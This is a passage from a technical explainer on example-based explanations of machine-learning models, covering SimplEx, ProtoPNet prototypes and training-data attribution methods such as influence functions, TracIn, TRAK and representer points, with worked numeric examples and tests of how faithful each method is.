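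$$\hat h=\sum_c w_c h_c,\qquad w_c\ge 0,\quad \sum_c w_c=1$$

The distance that remains, $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert$, is the corpus residual.

Suppose a patient's representation is (4, 3) and the corpus contains two patients, at (2, 2) and (6, 2). The best mixture gives each a weight of one half, which produces (4, 2) and leaves a residual of 1. If the doctor adds a third patient at (4, 5), weights of one third each reproduce (4, 3) exactly, and the residual is zero.

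SimplEx requires the step from the hidden layer to the output to be linear, so that the outputs mix in the same proportions as the representations. If the model's risk score is the sum of the two numbers, the three corpus patients score 4, 8 and 9. Their average, 7, is the score of the patient being explained. In a classifier, this works for the raw class scores but not for the probabilities the model computes from them.

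A large residual means that no mixture of corpus examples closely matches the model's representation of the input. If the corpus is typical of the training data, the model is probably extrapolating. If the doctor picked the corpus by hand, it may lack patients of that kind. The output can still be right in either case. With the two-patient corpus, a score that used only the first number would be 4 for both the patient and the mixture, despite the residual of 1.

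Crabbé and colleagues trained a prostate cancer model on American patients, then mixed 100 American patients with 100 British ones. The British patients tended to be older and at earlier stages of the disease. Sorting the patients by residual against an American corpus identified the British ones more reliably than sorting by distance to nearest neighbours. The separation was imperfect because some patients from the two countries resembled each other.

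A small residual doesn't mean that the prediction is correct. For one British patient whom the model misclassified, the American corpus gave a reassuring mixture of very similar patients, all classified correctly. In a British corpus, the patient with the largest weight had also been misclassified. The model represented the American and British patients similarly, but their outcomes differed.

The weights may also not be unique, since different sets of cases can produce the same mixture. The cases shown are then only one of several equally good explanations.

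Unlike plain retrieval, SimplEx also looks for the features that matter. It gradually changes a baseline, such as a blank image, into a corpus case and adds up how far each feature moves the representation towards that of the input being explained. On handwritten digits, blacking out the few pixels with the highest scores damaged the mixture more than blacking out those chosen by Integrated Gradients, an established way to score features. The advantage disappeared when the researchers blacked out more pixels. The scores also depend on the baseline, so they don't show conclusively which shared feature made two cases similar.

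### Contrasting cases

Similar cases with the same output give little idea of what would have changed it. A contrasting case, or nearest unlike neighbour, is the closest case for which the model gives a different output. A semi-factual is a distant case with the same output, and people often express one with "even if". Poché and colleagues define the two, for a model $h$ and an input $x$, as

$$\text{CF}(x)=\arg\min_{x':\,h(x')\neq h(x)} d(x,x'),\qquad \text{SF}(x)=\arg\max_{x':\,h(x')=h(x)} d(x,x')$$

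where $x'$ ranges over the training cases and $d$ is the chosen distance.

A model might approve loans only for people with incomes above 30,000, and so refuse an applicant with 20,000. The training data contains refused applicants with incomes of 2,000, 18,000 and 29,000, and approved ones with 31,000 and 45,000. The nearest similar case is the refused applicant with 18,000, and the contrasting case is the approved one with 31,000.

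The formula for the semi-factual picks the applicant with 2,000, who is furthest away, but the refusal of a poorer person explains little. The applicant with 29,000 is far more useful, because that refusal shows that even 9,000 more in income would not have been enough. Poché and colleagues' diagram places the semi-factual near the decision boundary, where the output changes, and this seems a better guide than the formula. The semi-factual at 29,000 and the contrasting case at 31,000 show that the boundary lies between those two incomes.

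With many features, the comparison becomes harder to interpret. An approved applicant might differ from the refused one in income, age, debts and employment, and the pair doesn't show which difference mattered. There may also be no close case in the available data. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, note that this limitation led researchers to generate artificial contrasting cases, which can be unrealistic. They also found that people who edit an image to correct its classification make larger changes than the minimum needed, and that the edited images are closer to typical members of the other class.

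### Networks that compare parts of an image

All these methods can explain an already trained network. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) instead built a network, ProtoPNet, whose predictions depend on comparisons with examples. ProtoPNet is a part-prototype network, meaning its prototypes represent parts of images, such as a woodpecker's head, rather than whole images.

ProtoPNet first turns a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches, each represented by a list of numbers. It compares every patch $z$ with every prototype $p$ and keeps the best match for each prototype:

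$$s_p=\max_z\log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+\varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the score finite when a patch matches exactly. The network multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up for each class. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 against a head prototype of that species and the wing scored 4.392 against a wing prototype. With weights of 1, these two matches would contribute 10.9 points to the species' total.

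Training has three stages, which can repeat. The first adjusts the patch representations and the prototypes together, to bring at least one patch of each image close to a prototype of its own class and keep its patches away from prototypes of other classes. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of its class, so that the prototype can be shown as part of a real image. The third adjusts the weights, pushing those between prototypes and other classes towards zero, so that the network relies less on ruling out species.

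With ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes. It was more accurate with two of the six underlying networks.

Because the scores produce the output, they cannot disagree with the prediction, and nobody needs to fit a separate explanation afterwards. This is an advantage over post-hoc methods, although it requires training a new model. However, the scores explain only the final steps. The layers that turn patches into numbers are still a black box, so a viewer can see that two patches scored as similar but not why. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, likewise separates using prototypes in a prediction from making their meaning clear.

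### Testing whether the network's similarity matches ours

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if the network treats two patches as similar exactly when they look alike to a person. They tested this condition in both directions.

In the first experiment, researchers added faint noise to photographs of birds, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They chose the noise so that a prototype would best match a different part of the image. In one example, a prototype of a head matched the bird's head in the original photograph, but matched its stomach even more strongly after the noise was added. The photographs looked the same to people, and the network still classified them correctly.

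Hoffmann and colleagues tried this with the five best-matching prototypes on each of 200 photographs. They succeeded for at least one prototype on 99.5 percent of photographs with one version of the network and 93.0 percent with a second. Training on deliberately altered images reduced these success rates to 34.0 and 27.0 percent, but accuracy on ordinary photographs also fell, from 75.8 to 56.3 percent for the first version and from 79.6 to 58.8 percent for the second.

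In the second experiment, which involved no attacker, the researchers applied strong JPEG compression to the photographs of 100 of the 200 species and trained new networks. This compression leaves marks that people barely notice. Accuracy was 80 to 82 percent on test photographs with the same pattern of compression but fell to 45 to 50 percent on the uncompressed originals. The similarity scores of the leading prototypes also dropped sharply in the examples the researchers show.

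The networks had learned a spurious correlation between compression and species, but the explanations showed heads and wings. This result is the more worrying one in practice, because data from different sources often differs in such ways, as the X-rays from two hospitals did in the pneumonia network's training data. Compressing random training images of every species largely fixed the accuracy and made the scores steadier, though not completely stable. However, only someone who already suspected that compression was the problem would know to try this.

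### How many prototypes a full explanation needs

ProtoPNet's explanations usually show about ten prototypes, but the output depends on every prototype in the model. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which an explanation must contain enough facts about the hidden representation to guarantee the prediction.

Suppose two species have two prototypes each, with scores of 6 and 4 for the first species and 3 and 1 for the second. Each score counts only towards its own species. If the explanation lists only the highest score, the reader knows the others are between 0 and 6, so the second species could have as many as 12 points. Listing the top two shows that the first species has 10 points and the second has at most 8, so the model predicts the first species.

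In *Beyond $L_2$*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) applied this standard to several networks trained on the 200 bird species. ProtoPNet needed 314 prototypes on average, far more than anyone would read. PIP-Net, a later design with few connections between prototypes and classes, needed 18 and was about as accurate. Removing redundant prototypes first would lower these counts. A short list with a guarantee is a clear improvement, but a reader still can't tell from it what any prototype means.

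### Open problems and newer designs

In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on part-prototype models, 42 of them about images. They found no established way to choose the number of prototypes. A small number is easier to read, but a larger one lets the model learn more meaningful parts. Different training runs can also produce different prototypes for the same task, and researchers don't agree on how to evaluate the explanations.

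The most basic problem is that a match between two patches does not show whether colour, shape or texture produced it. Several newer models address part of this problem.

| Model | What it changes | What remains unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPool, PIP-Net | Classes share prototypes, which reduces duplicates | The best number of prototypes |
| ProtoConcepts | Each prototype appears as several patches | Viewers still have to infer what the patches share |
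| LucidPPN | Colour has its own score | Shape and texture are still mixed together |
| ProtoPDebug | People flag misleading prototypes, and further training suppresses them | Mistaken or hostile feedback can harm the model |

Other work examines where in an image a match occurs. ProtoPNet enlarges its coarse grid of scores to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest-scoring area, but the patch representation may depend on pixels outside that box. ProtoPFaith replaces the enlarged grid with an estimate of each pixel's contribution. *ProtoMask* (2025) uses image segmentation, which divides a picture into meaningful regions, to make the prototypes easier to interpret.

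Some shortcuts are visible in the prototypes. Elhadri and colleagues describe a PIP-Net model for skin lesions that learned a prototype of the coloured patches found only in photographs of benign lesions. A person can recognise that problem at a glance, unlike the marks left by compression, so part-prototype models seem better suited to finding visible shortcuts than hidden ones.

A vision-language model, which produces text about images, could caption what a prototype responds to, for example as "a head with orange and blue colouring". Elhadri and colleagues warn that such a caption describes what the vision-language model detects in the patch, which may not match what the original model uses. They consider controlled changes more faithful, such as altering the colour of a patch and checking whether the prototype still matches. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for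 Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) had already added a separate method to explain the prototypes that ProtoPNet learns, so even a network designed to be interpretable may need a post-hoc explanation.

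## Estimating which training examples shaped a decision

Similar cases don't reliably show which training examples shaped a decision. The direct test is to retrain the model without one example and measure the change in its output, called the leave-one-out effect. Doing this for a whole dataset takes one retraining per example, so a standard set of 55,000 handwritten digits would require training 55,000 more models.

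*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) shows how to estimate a training example's effect on a prediction without retraining the model. It adapts influence functions, which statisticians have used since the 1970s to study how much a single observation affects an estimate.

### Deriving the influence function

Training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise its average loss. The loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on example $z$. With $n$ training examples, the average loss is $R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$, and $\hat\theta$ is the value of $\theta$ that minimises it.

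Deleting an example is an abrupt change, but calculus can handle a slight change in its weight. Suppose example $z$ receives a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The new best parameters, $\hat\theta_\epsilon$, minimise $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$, and at a minimum the slope is zero in every direction:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

Here $\nabla$ stands for the gradient, which lists the slope for each parameter. Before the change, $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ was also zero. If the parameters move only slightly, $\nabla R$ becomes about $H(\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta)$, where $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves. Solving for the shift gives

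$$\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta\approx-\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Every example starts with a weight of $1/n$, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon=-1/n$. The parameters then move by about $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. The last step is to follow this shift to the query $q$, the input whose output needs explaining. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the query's loss gives the influence of $z$ on $q$:

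$$I(z,q)=\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

This is the estimated rise in the query's loss after removing $z$. It is positive if the example helped and negative if it did harm. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that Koh and Liang's formula has the opposite sign because it describes adding weight to the example. The loss also depends on which label the query is given. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the model's predicted label, so removing a helpful example would lower the model's confidence in its own prediction.

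The gradient of $z$ gives the strength and direction of that example's pull on the parameters, and it is large when the model fits $z$ badly. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into a change in the parameters. Koh and Liang describe it as the resistance of the other training examples. The parameters change most in directions that hardly raise the loss on the rest of the data. The gradient of the query then determines how much of that change affects this particular output.

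### An example with four numbers

Suppose the data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model is a single estimate $\theta$ that minimises the average squared loss $(x-\theta)^2$. The best estimate is the mean, 4. At that point the gradient for the number 10 is 2 × (4 − 10) = −12, and the Hessian is 2. The formula therefore predicts that removing 10 will move the estimate by ¼ × (−12 ÷ 2) = −1.5. The estimate actually moves by −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

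Suppose the query is a new observation with the value 1. Its loss is 9 and its gradient is 6, so the influence of the number 10 is 6 × (−1.5) = −9. The loss actually falls from 9 to 1, a change of −8.

| Number removed | Predicted move of the estimate | True move | Influence on the query's loss | True change in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.75 | +1.00 | +4.5 | +7.0 |
| 2 | +0.50 | +0.67 | +3.0 | +4.4 |
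| 3 | +0.25 | +0.33 | +1.5 | +2.1 |
| 10 | −1.50 | −2.00 | −9.0 | −8.0 |

Every predicted move is three-quarters of the true one, because the formula uses the curvature of all four examples even though removing one takes away a quarter of it. With 1,000 numbers, the shortfall would be only 0.1 percent, but it can stay large in a big dataset if one unusual example supplies most of the curvature in some direction. The loss columns contain a second error, because the slope of the query's loss changes as the estimate moves. For the number 10, the two errors partly cancel. The formula still ranks the four numbers correctly.

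### Approximating the curvature

For a model with $p$ parameters, the Hessian has $p^2$ entries, so a model with a million parameters has a trillion entries in its Hessian. Koh and Liang avoid constructing the full matrix. For each query, they approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and the query's gradient through a series of multiplications, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. After that, each training example requires only its own gradient and one dot product (multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results).

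Even this can be slow, and the derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, which is rarely true of neural networks. The usual remedy, damping, adds a constant to the Hessian's diagonal so that it has a usable inverse. Sindlinger and colleagues note that such fixes move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect.

Gradient similarity, the simplest substitute, leaves out the Hessian and compares the training example's gradient directly with the query's. This can miss harmful training examples that have the same label as the query. Koh and Liang tested a query image of a 7 against training images of 1s and 7s. Without the Hessian, every 7 appeared helpful and every 1 appeared harmful, but when they included it, many of the harmful images were 7s.

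K-FAC stores an approximation of the curvature. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. K-FAC replaces that part with the Kronecker product of two matrices of a million entries each, one built from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. Inverting these two smaller matrices gives the inverse of the whole product. EK-FAC then corrects how strongly the approximation curves in each of its main directions. K-FAC needs one pass over the training data, and EK-FAC needs a second. Sindlinger and colleagues skipped the second pass because the correction didn't clearly improve their results.

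TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) compresses the gradients and needs only a handful of trained models. It takes less computation than datamodels, an approach that trains thousands of models on random subsets of the data and fits a linear rule to predict a model's output from which examples were in its subset. TRAK treats each network as if it were a logistic regression whose input features are the example's gradient. A random projection multiplies this gradient by a random matrix, which shortens it to far fewer numbers while roughly preserving dot products. This makes the curvature matrix small enough to invert.

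Park and colleagues base TRAK on a classical estimate of the leave-one-out effect in logistic regression. The estimate's denominator corrects for the curvature lost when a training example is removed. The same kind of correction would change −1.5 to −2 in the four-number example. They report that TRAK can match datamodels while running 100 to 1,000 times faster.

Scores computed from several models describe the training procedure more than any single model. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) found that datamodels sometimes explained the opposite label when an input was ambiguous. About a fifth of the models trained on subsets of the training data predicted a different class from the model being explained.

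### Dividing up the output among training examples

Representer points avoid the question of retraining. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, write the model's class scores as a sum with one term for each training example. To do this, they add a penalty to the training objective, $\lambda$ times the squared size of the last layer's weights. At a minimum, the pull of this penalty exactly balances the pull of the training examples, so the weights are themselves a sum over the examples. For a query with last hidden representation $f_q$, the scores are then

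$$\Phi(q)=\sum_i \alpha_i\, f_i^\top f_q,\qquad \alpha_i=-\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial \Phi_i}$$

An example contributes a lot if its representation aligns with the query's and the model fits its label poorly. If the example's weight $\alpha_i$ for a class is 0.5 and the dot product of the two representations is 4, the example adds 2 points to that class's score.

For a model that already exists, Yeh and colleagues refit only the last layer so that it reproduces the model's outputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, this took 7 seconds once and then 0.1 seconds per query, compared with 267 seconds per query for influence functions. The method is faster because it ignores how the training examples shaped the earlier layers, which produce the representations. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) suggests that the method could count as part of the model's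 design, since it requires a penalty on the last layer. The sum of the training examples' contributions accurately breaks down the refitted model's scores, but it doesn't predict what retraining without an example would do.

### Following the training run

Influence functions use only the final parameters. TracIn instead tracks the query's loss during training. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from an ideal version that adds up how much the loss falls at every step that uses example $z$. Since this would require replaying the whole run, the practical version uses $k$ checkpoints, which are saved copies of the parameters:

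$$\text{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)^\top\nabla L(q,\theta_i)$$

The step size $\eta_i$ controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Computing the score requires only gradients, and Garima and colleagues often use just those of the last layer. They saw that different classes were prominent at different checkpoints, probably because the network learned them at different times. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that relying on selected checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate.

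In the example with four numbers, suppose training starts from an estimate of 0 with a step size of 0.01, and the query is again 1. The first step, on the number 10, raises the estimate to 0.2, which is closer to the query, so the step scores 0.01 × (−20) × (−2) = +0.40. Once the estimate has reached 4, another step on 10 moves it further from the query and scores 0.01 × (−12) × 6 = −0.72. With checkpoints at these two points, the total TracIn score for the number 10 is −0.32.

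In the ideal version of TracIn, the scores of all the training examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss during training. The influence scores in the table add up to zero, because the examples' gradients cancel at the minimum of the training loss. The two methods also treat duplicates differently. If a dataset contains two copies of a photograph, removing one may change nothing, so its leave-one-out effect is close to zero, while TracIn credits both. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage. That seems right for finding where the model learned something, but not for deciding whether to delete a photograph.

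TracIn also ignores what happens to a change after the step that caused it. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, analyse methods that follow the change to the end of the run. If training had skipped example $z$ at step $s$ of a run that ends with the parameters $\theta_T$, the query's final loss would have been higher by about

$$\eta_s\,\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^\top\Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(\mathrm{Id}-\eta_t H_t)\Big]\nabla L(z,\theta_s)$$

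where $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity matrix and $H_t$ is the curvature at step $t$. The product in brackets describes how each later step shrinks or redirects the original change. With a step size of 0.1 and a Hessian of 2, each later step keeps 80 percent of it, so only 11 percent is left after ten steps.

An efficient version of this calculation takes time proportional to the number of training steps. The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most modern models train with AdamW, which carries momentum between steps and scales each parameter's update separately. Deng and colleagues derived a version that also tracks the momentum and scaling.

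SOURCE and MAGIC also follow the training run. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each one, so a few checkpoints are enough. MAGIC makes the run exactly repeatable and differentiates backwards through every step. This avoids approximating the curvature, but predicting the effect of removing a training example still means extrapolating from a small change in that example's weight. Sindlinger and colleagues left out both methods because neither scales well to many queries.

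The influence formula is symmetric in $z$ and $q$, so a small training step on the query should change the loss most on the examples that influence the query most. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to text that a language model has written, using two copies of the model. Ten training steps make the text more likely in one copy and less likely in the other. The training passages are then ranked by the absolute difference between their losses in the two copies. This method needs no gradients for individual passages at query time, but the absolute difference doesn't show whether a passage helped or did harm.

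### Why the same examples keep appearing

Almost all these scores include the training example's gradient as a factor, and the gradient is largest for examples that the model fits badly. In logistic regression, its size is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the label other than the recorded one. Other things being equal, an example whose recorded label gets a probability of 10 percent has 90 times the influence of one whose recorded label gets 99 percent. Mislabelled examples and outliers therefore rank highly for many unrelated queries. Garima and colleagues filtered misclassified examples out of their lists for this reason.

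*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) measured how often this happens and proposed dividing each influence score by $\lVert H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\rVert$. This norm is proportional to how far removing the example would move the parameters overall. Suppose removing an outlier would shift two parameters by (6, 6), while removing an ordinary example would shift them by (2, 0). For a query with gradient (1, 0), the outlier scores 6 and the ordinary example 2. After the division, the outlier scores 0.71 and the ordinary example 1.

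Barshan and colleagues found the most helpful training example for each of 10,000 queries on two datasets. The table shows how many different examples they found and the average probability the model gave to those examples' labels.

| Data | Score | Different top examples | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Influence | 2,704 | 0.17 |
| Handwritten digits | Relative influence | 8,582 | 0.93 |
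| CIFAR-10 photographs | Influence | 2,279 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Relative influence | 8,264 | 0.92 |

In a model that classifies surnames by language, the top training examples for the Russian name "Vasyukov" were Russian names that the model had misclassified as Japanese, such as "Tokovoi" and "Nasikan". Relative influence returned "Gasyukov", "Tsayukov" and other names ending in "kov".

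The high scores of outliers can reflect a real effect, although *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) describes them as overestimates. When Barshan and colleagues retrained the digit model without the example ranked highest by plain influence, the query's loss changed by 0.0106 on average, compared with 0.0084 for relative influence. Removing the plain-influence example also moved the parameters about ten times as far. Relative influence therefore finds examples that affect the query almost as much but affect everything else far less.

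A training example that recurs across several explanations can also be informative. Yeh and colleagues studied a classifier that mistook 12 photographs of antelopes for deer, and found the same four training images among the strongest evidence against "antelope" in all 12 cases. These images showed antelopes alongside other animals but were labeled as the other animal, so someone repairing the dataset would want to see them.

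### Requiring relevance to the query

Nematov and colleagues' method, AIDE, keeps outliers if they are relevant to the query. It first selects training examples with unusually strong influence, then chooses a small set that balances influence, similarity to the query in the model's internal representation, and variety. In their experiments, they weighted influence at 0.2 and similarity at 0.8. If both run from 0 to 1, an outlier with an influence of 1 and a similarity of 0.1 scores 0.28, while an example with an influence of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.80.

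AIDE then sorts the examples by their effect and their label:

| Effect on the query | Same label as the prediction | Different label |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Support | Support by contrast |
| Harmful | Oppose by contrast | Oppose |

The user sees the two helpful groups for a correct prediction, "support" and "oppose" for an ambiguous one, and all four groups for a wrong one. In one case, a classifier had labelled a photograph of a fish "dog". The supporting dog photographs all contained people, but the contrasting fish photographs did not. Nematov and colleagues then found people in other fish photographs that the model had misclassified. The presence of people is therefore a likely cause of the error, although removing them from the photographs would have been a stronger test.

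Nematov and colleagues also tested the methods on a rule they had planted in the data, that French messages are usually spam. They added 110 French messages to a set of texts with no French, labelling 88 spam and 22 not spam. For French queries, a good list of harmful examples should contain the 22 exceptions. These made up 91 percent of the list for plain influence and 90 percent for AIDE, but only 25 percent for relative influence, which gave them less weight because of their high loss.

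The relevance requirement also has a drawback. Once an example passes the first filter, AIDE gives similarity much more weight than influence, so its lists will tend to look sensible whether or not the chosen examples had the largest effects.

### Influential examples and typical ones

Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict whether they would return to hospital within 30 days. They removed all but four of the children from the training data, and three of those four had returned. The model then made mistakes on many other children. For one of these mistakes, the four children in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The three who had returned made the prediction worse, and the fourth made it better. The model's coefficients didn't reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had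 a larger coefficient than the one for being a child.

A short list of prototypes would probably leave out four children among 20,000 patients, because they are not typical of the dataset. An influential example can also belong to a class other than the predicted one. In another of Koh and Liang's experiments, some of the training images that most helped a network recognise a fish were photographs of dogs.

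Conversely, a typical example can have almost no influence. The bird classifier's training set includes 95 photographs of waterbirds on water. If any one of them is removed, the background is still the better predictor, so the classifier learns the same rule and still labels the sparrow at the pond "waterbird". Each photograph therefore has a leave-one-out effect of about zero, even though the 95 together are the main reason for the error. Sindlinger and colleagues list such group effects among the known weaknesses of the leave-one-out approach.

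## Testing whether influential examples are the real source

An influence score estimates how much a model's output would change if a training example were removed and the model retrained. Researchers test these estimates in several ways, and a method that does well on one test can do badly on another.

### Three kinds of test

The most direct test measures the leave-one-out effects of some training examples and correlates them with the method's scores. Pearson correlation measures how closely the numbers follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation compares only the rankings. Both run from −1 to 1. This test can overlook sources that come in groups, such as the 95 photographs of waterbirds on water, because a method that scores each of them at zero would pass.

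In another test, the tester retrains the model on many random subsets of the data and computes the linear datamodeling score, which is the Spearman correlation between the outputs the method predicts and the actual outputs. Each subset leaves out many examples at once, so the effects are larger and easier to measure. But a random half of the bird photographs will almost always include dozens of those 95, so this test would hardly ever show what happens when all 95 are removed.

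The test that uses the least compute needs no retraining. The tester finds or plants documents that contain a fact, asks the model about the fact, and checks whether the method ranks those documents at the top. However, a document can state a fact without being the reason the model knows it. A method can also find the document through shared words without using the model at all, as the usual baseline, BM25, does. This search formula ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, note that BM25 beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. The benchmarks differ in several ways at once, so the reason is unclear.

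### Early doubts about deep networks

For logistic regression and similar models, influence functions predict the results of retraining well. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested whether this holds for neural networks. They first used the iris data to train a network small enough for them to calculate its Hessian exactly. When they trained it with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the Spearman correlation between the influence estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97. Without the penalty, it was 0.508. Increasing the network's width from 8 to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

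The accuracy of the estimates also varied greatly with the query. On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues found that even the leave-one-out effects were noisy, so a low correlation there could come from that noise instead of from errors in the estimates. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) later re-examined these experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* because the reason for the fragility was still unclear.

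### What influence functions approximate

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) gave a more precise diagnosis, splitting the gap between influence estimates and the results of retraining into five parts.

| Part of the gap | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Warm start | The estimate describes a shift from the trained parameters, but retraining from scratch can end somewhere else entirely |
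| Proximity | Damping holds the new parameters close to the old ones |
| Non-convergence | Training usually stops early, so further training would change the model even if no example were removed |
| Linearisation | The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line |
| Solver | Software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian |

In all the neural networks they tested, the first three parts accounted for most of the gap. These are differences between two quantities, whereas linearisation and solver error are mistakes in calculating one of them. Bae and colleagues therefore defined the quantity that influence functions do approximate, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. For a trained model with parameters $\theta^s$, it is the set of parameters that minimises

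$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\theta^s,x_i)\big)-\epsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data. For the usual losses, this means training the model on its own current predictions instead of the labels. The second term rewards a higher loss on the example $z$, and the third keeps the parameters near their current values. The result is a model that has partly unlearned $z$ while changing as little else as possible.

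The next table shows how the influence estimates correlated with three kinds of ground truth on handwritten digits. Bae and colleagues deleted only 20 random examples, one at a time, so the individual figures are rough.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
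| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

These are Spearman correlations. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not necessarily fragile, but accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining from scratch without an example. They argue that this is enough for uses such as finding mislabelled examples, which seems right because a label error should stand out under either definition. It is less helpful for explanation, because someone who reads that an example was influential will probably assume that the output would have been different without it. For these networks, the scores were almost unrelated to the results of retraining from scratch.

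Later work has adopted this response as the new target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) presents its estimates as approximations of it, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses it as the reference for evaluating the influence of groups of examples. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes more broadly that researchers should state which quantity they want before judging an approximation of it.

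### Randomness between training runs

Training a network twice on the same data usually gives two different models, because the initial parameters and the order of the examples are random. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that attribution should target the distribution of outputs across runs. On their view, leave-one-out retraining is noisy but still valid, so low agreement with a single retrained model is expected.

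Comparing one training run that includes an example with one that omits it can reveal almost nothing about the example's effect, because predictions also vary randomly between runs. Suppose the probability of "waterbird" for a query varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing one photograph lowers the average probability by 0.001. A tester would need about 20,000 runs with the photograph and 20,000 without it to make that difference twice its standard error.

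An example can also matter without changing a model's average prediction. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a data point whose removal barely shifted the average prediction but made predictions vary far more from run to run. They found similar cases among handwritten digits, where removing certain images would make a network's output more consistent. The linear datamodeling score compares only averages, so a method would gain nothing on it by finding such examples. The researchers propose versions that also compare the spread or the whole distribution of predictions.

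A mathematical result gives influence functions a firmer basis in deep learning. Under certain conditions, and after enough training, the influence formula gives nearly the same answer as methods that follow a change through the whole training run, even if the loss does not have a single minimum. In a test on concrete-strength data, the correlation between the two rose to about 90 percent late in training.

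The scores from one model are still unreliable. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all give inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changes. Averaging over training runs makes the scores steadier but less specific to the model being explained.

Deng and colleagues removed most of the randomness by holding the run fixed. They left an example out of a single training step, replayed the remaining steps, and compared the change in loss with the estimate for plain gradient descent and with their own estimate for AdamW, the optimiser they had used. For Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, the Spearman correlation at the smallest step size was 0.665 for the AdamW estimate and 0.330 for the plain one. At the largest step size, the correlations fell to 0.276 and 0.156, because larger steps make the straight-line approximation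 less accurate. The test measures only the effect of one use of an example in one run, however high the correlation.

### Removing a property and retraining

Earlier evaluations on language models' pretraining text did not check whether the supposed source had taught the model anything. Sindlinger and colleagues added that check. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences containing that property. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For those queries, they counted how many of the ten most influential sentences had the property.

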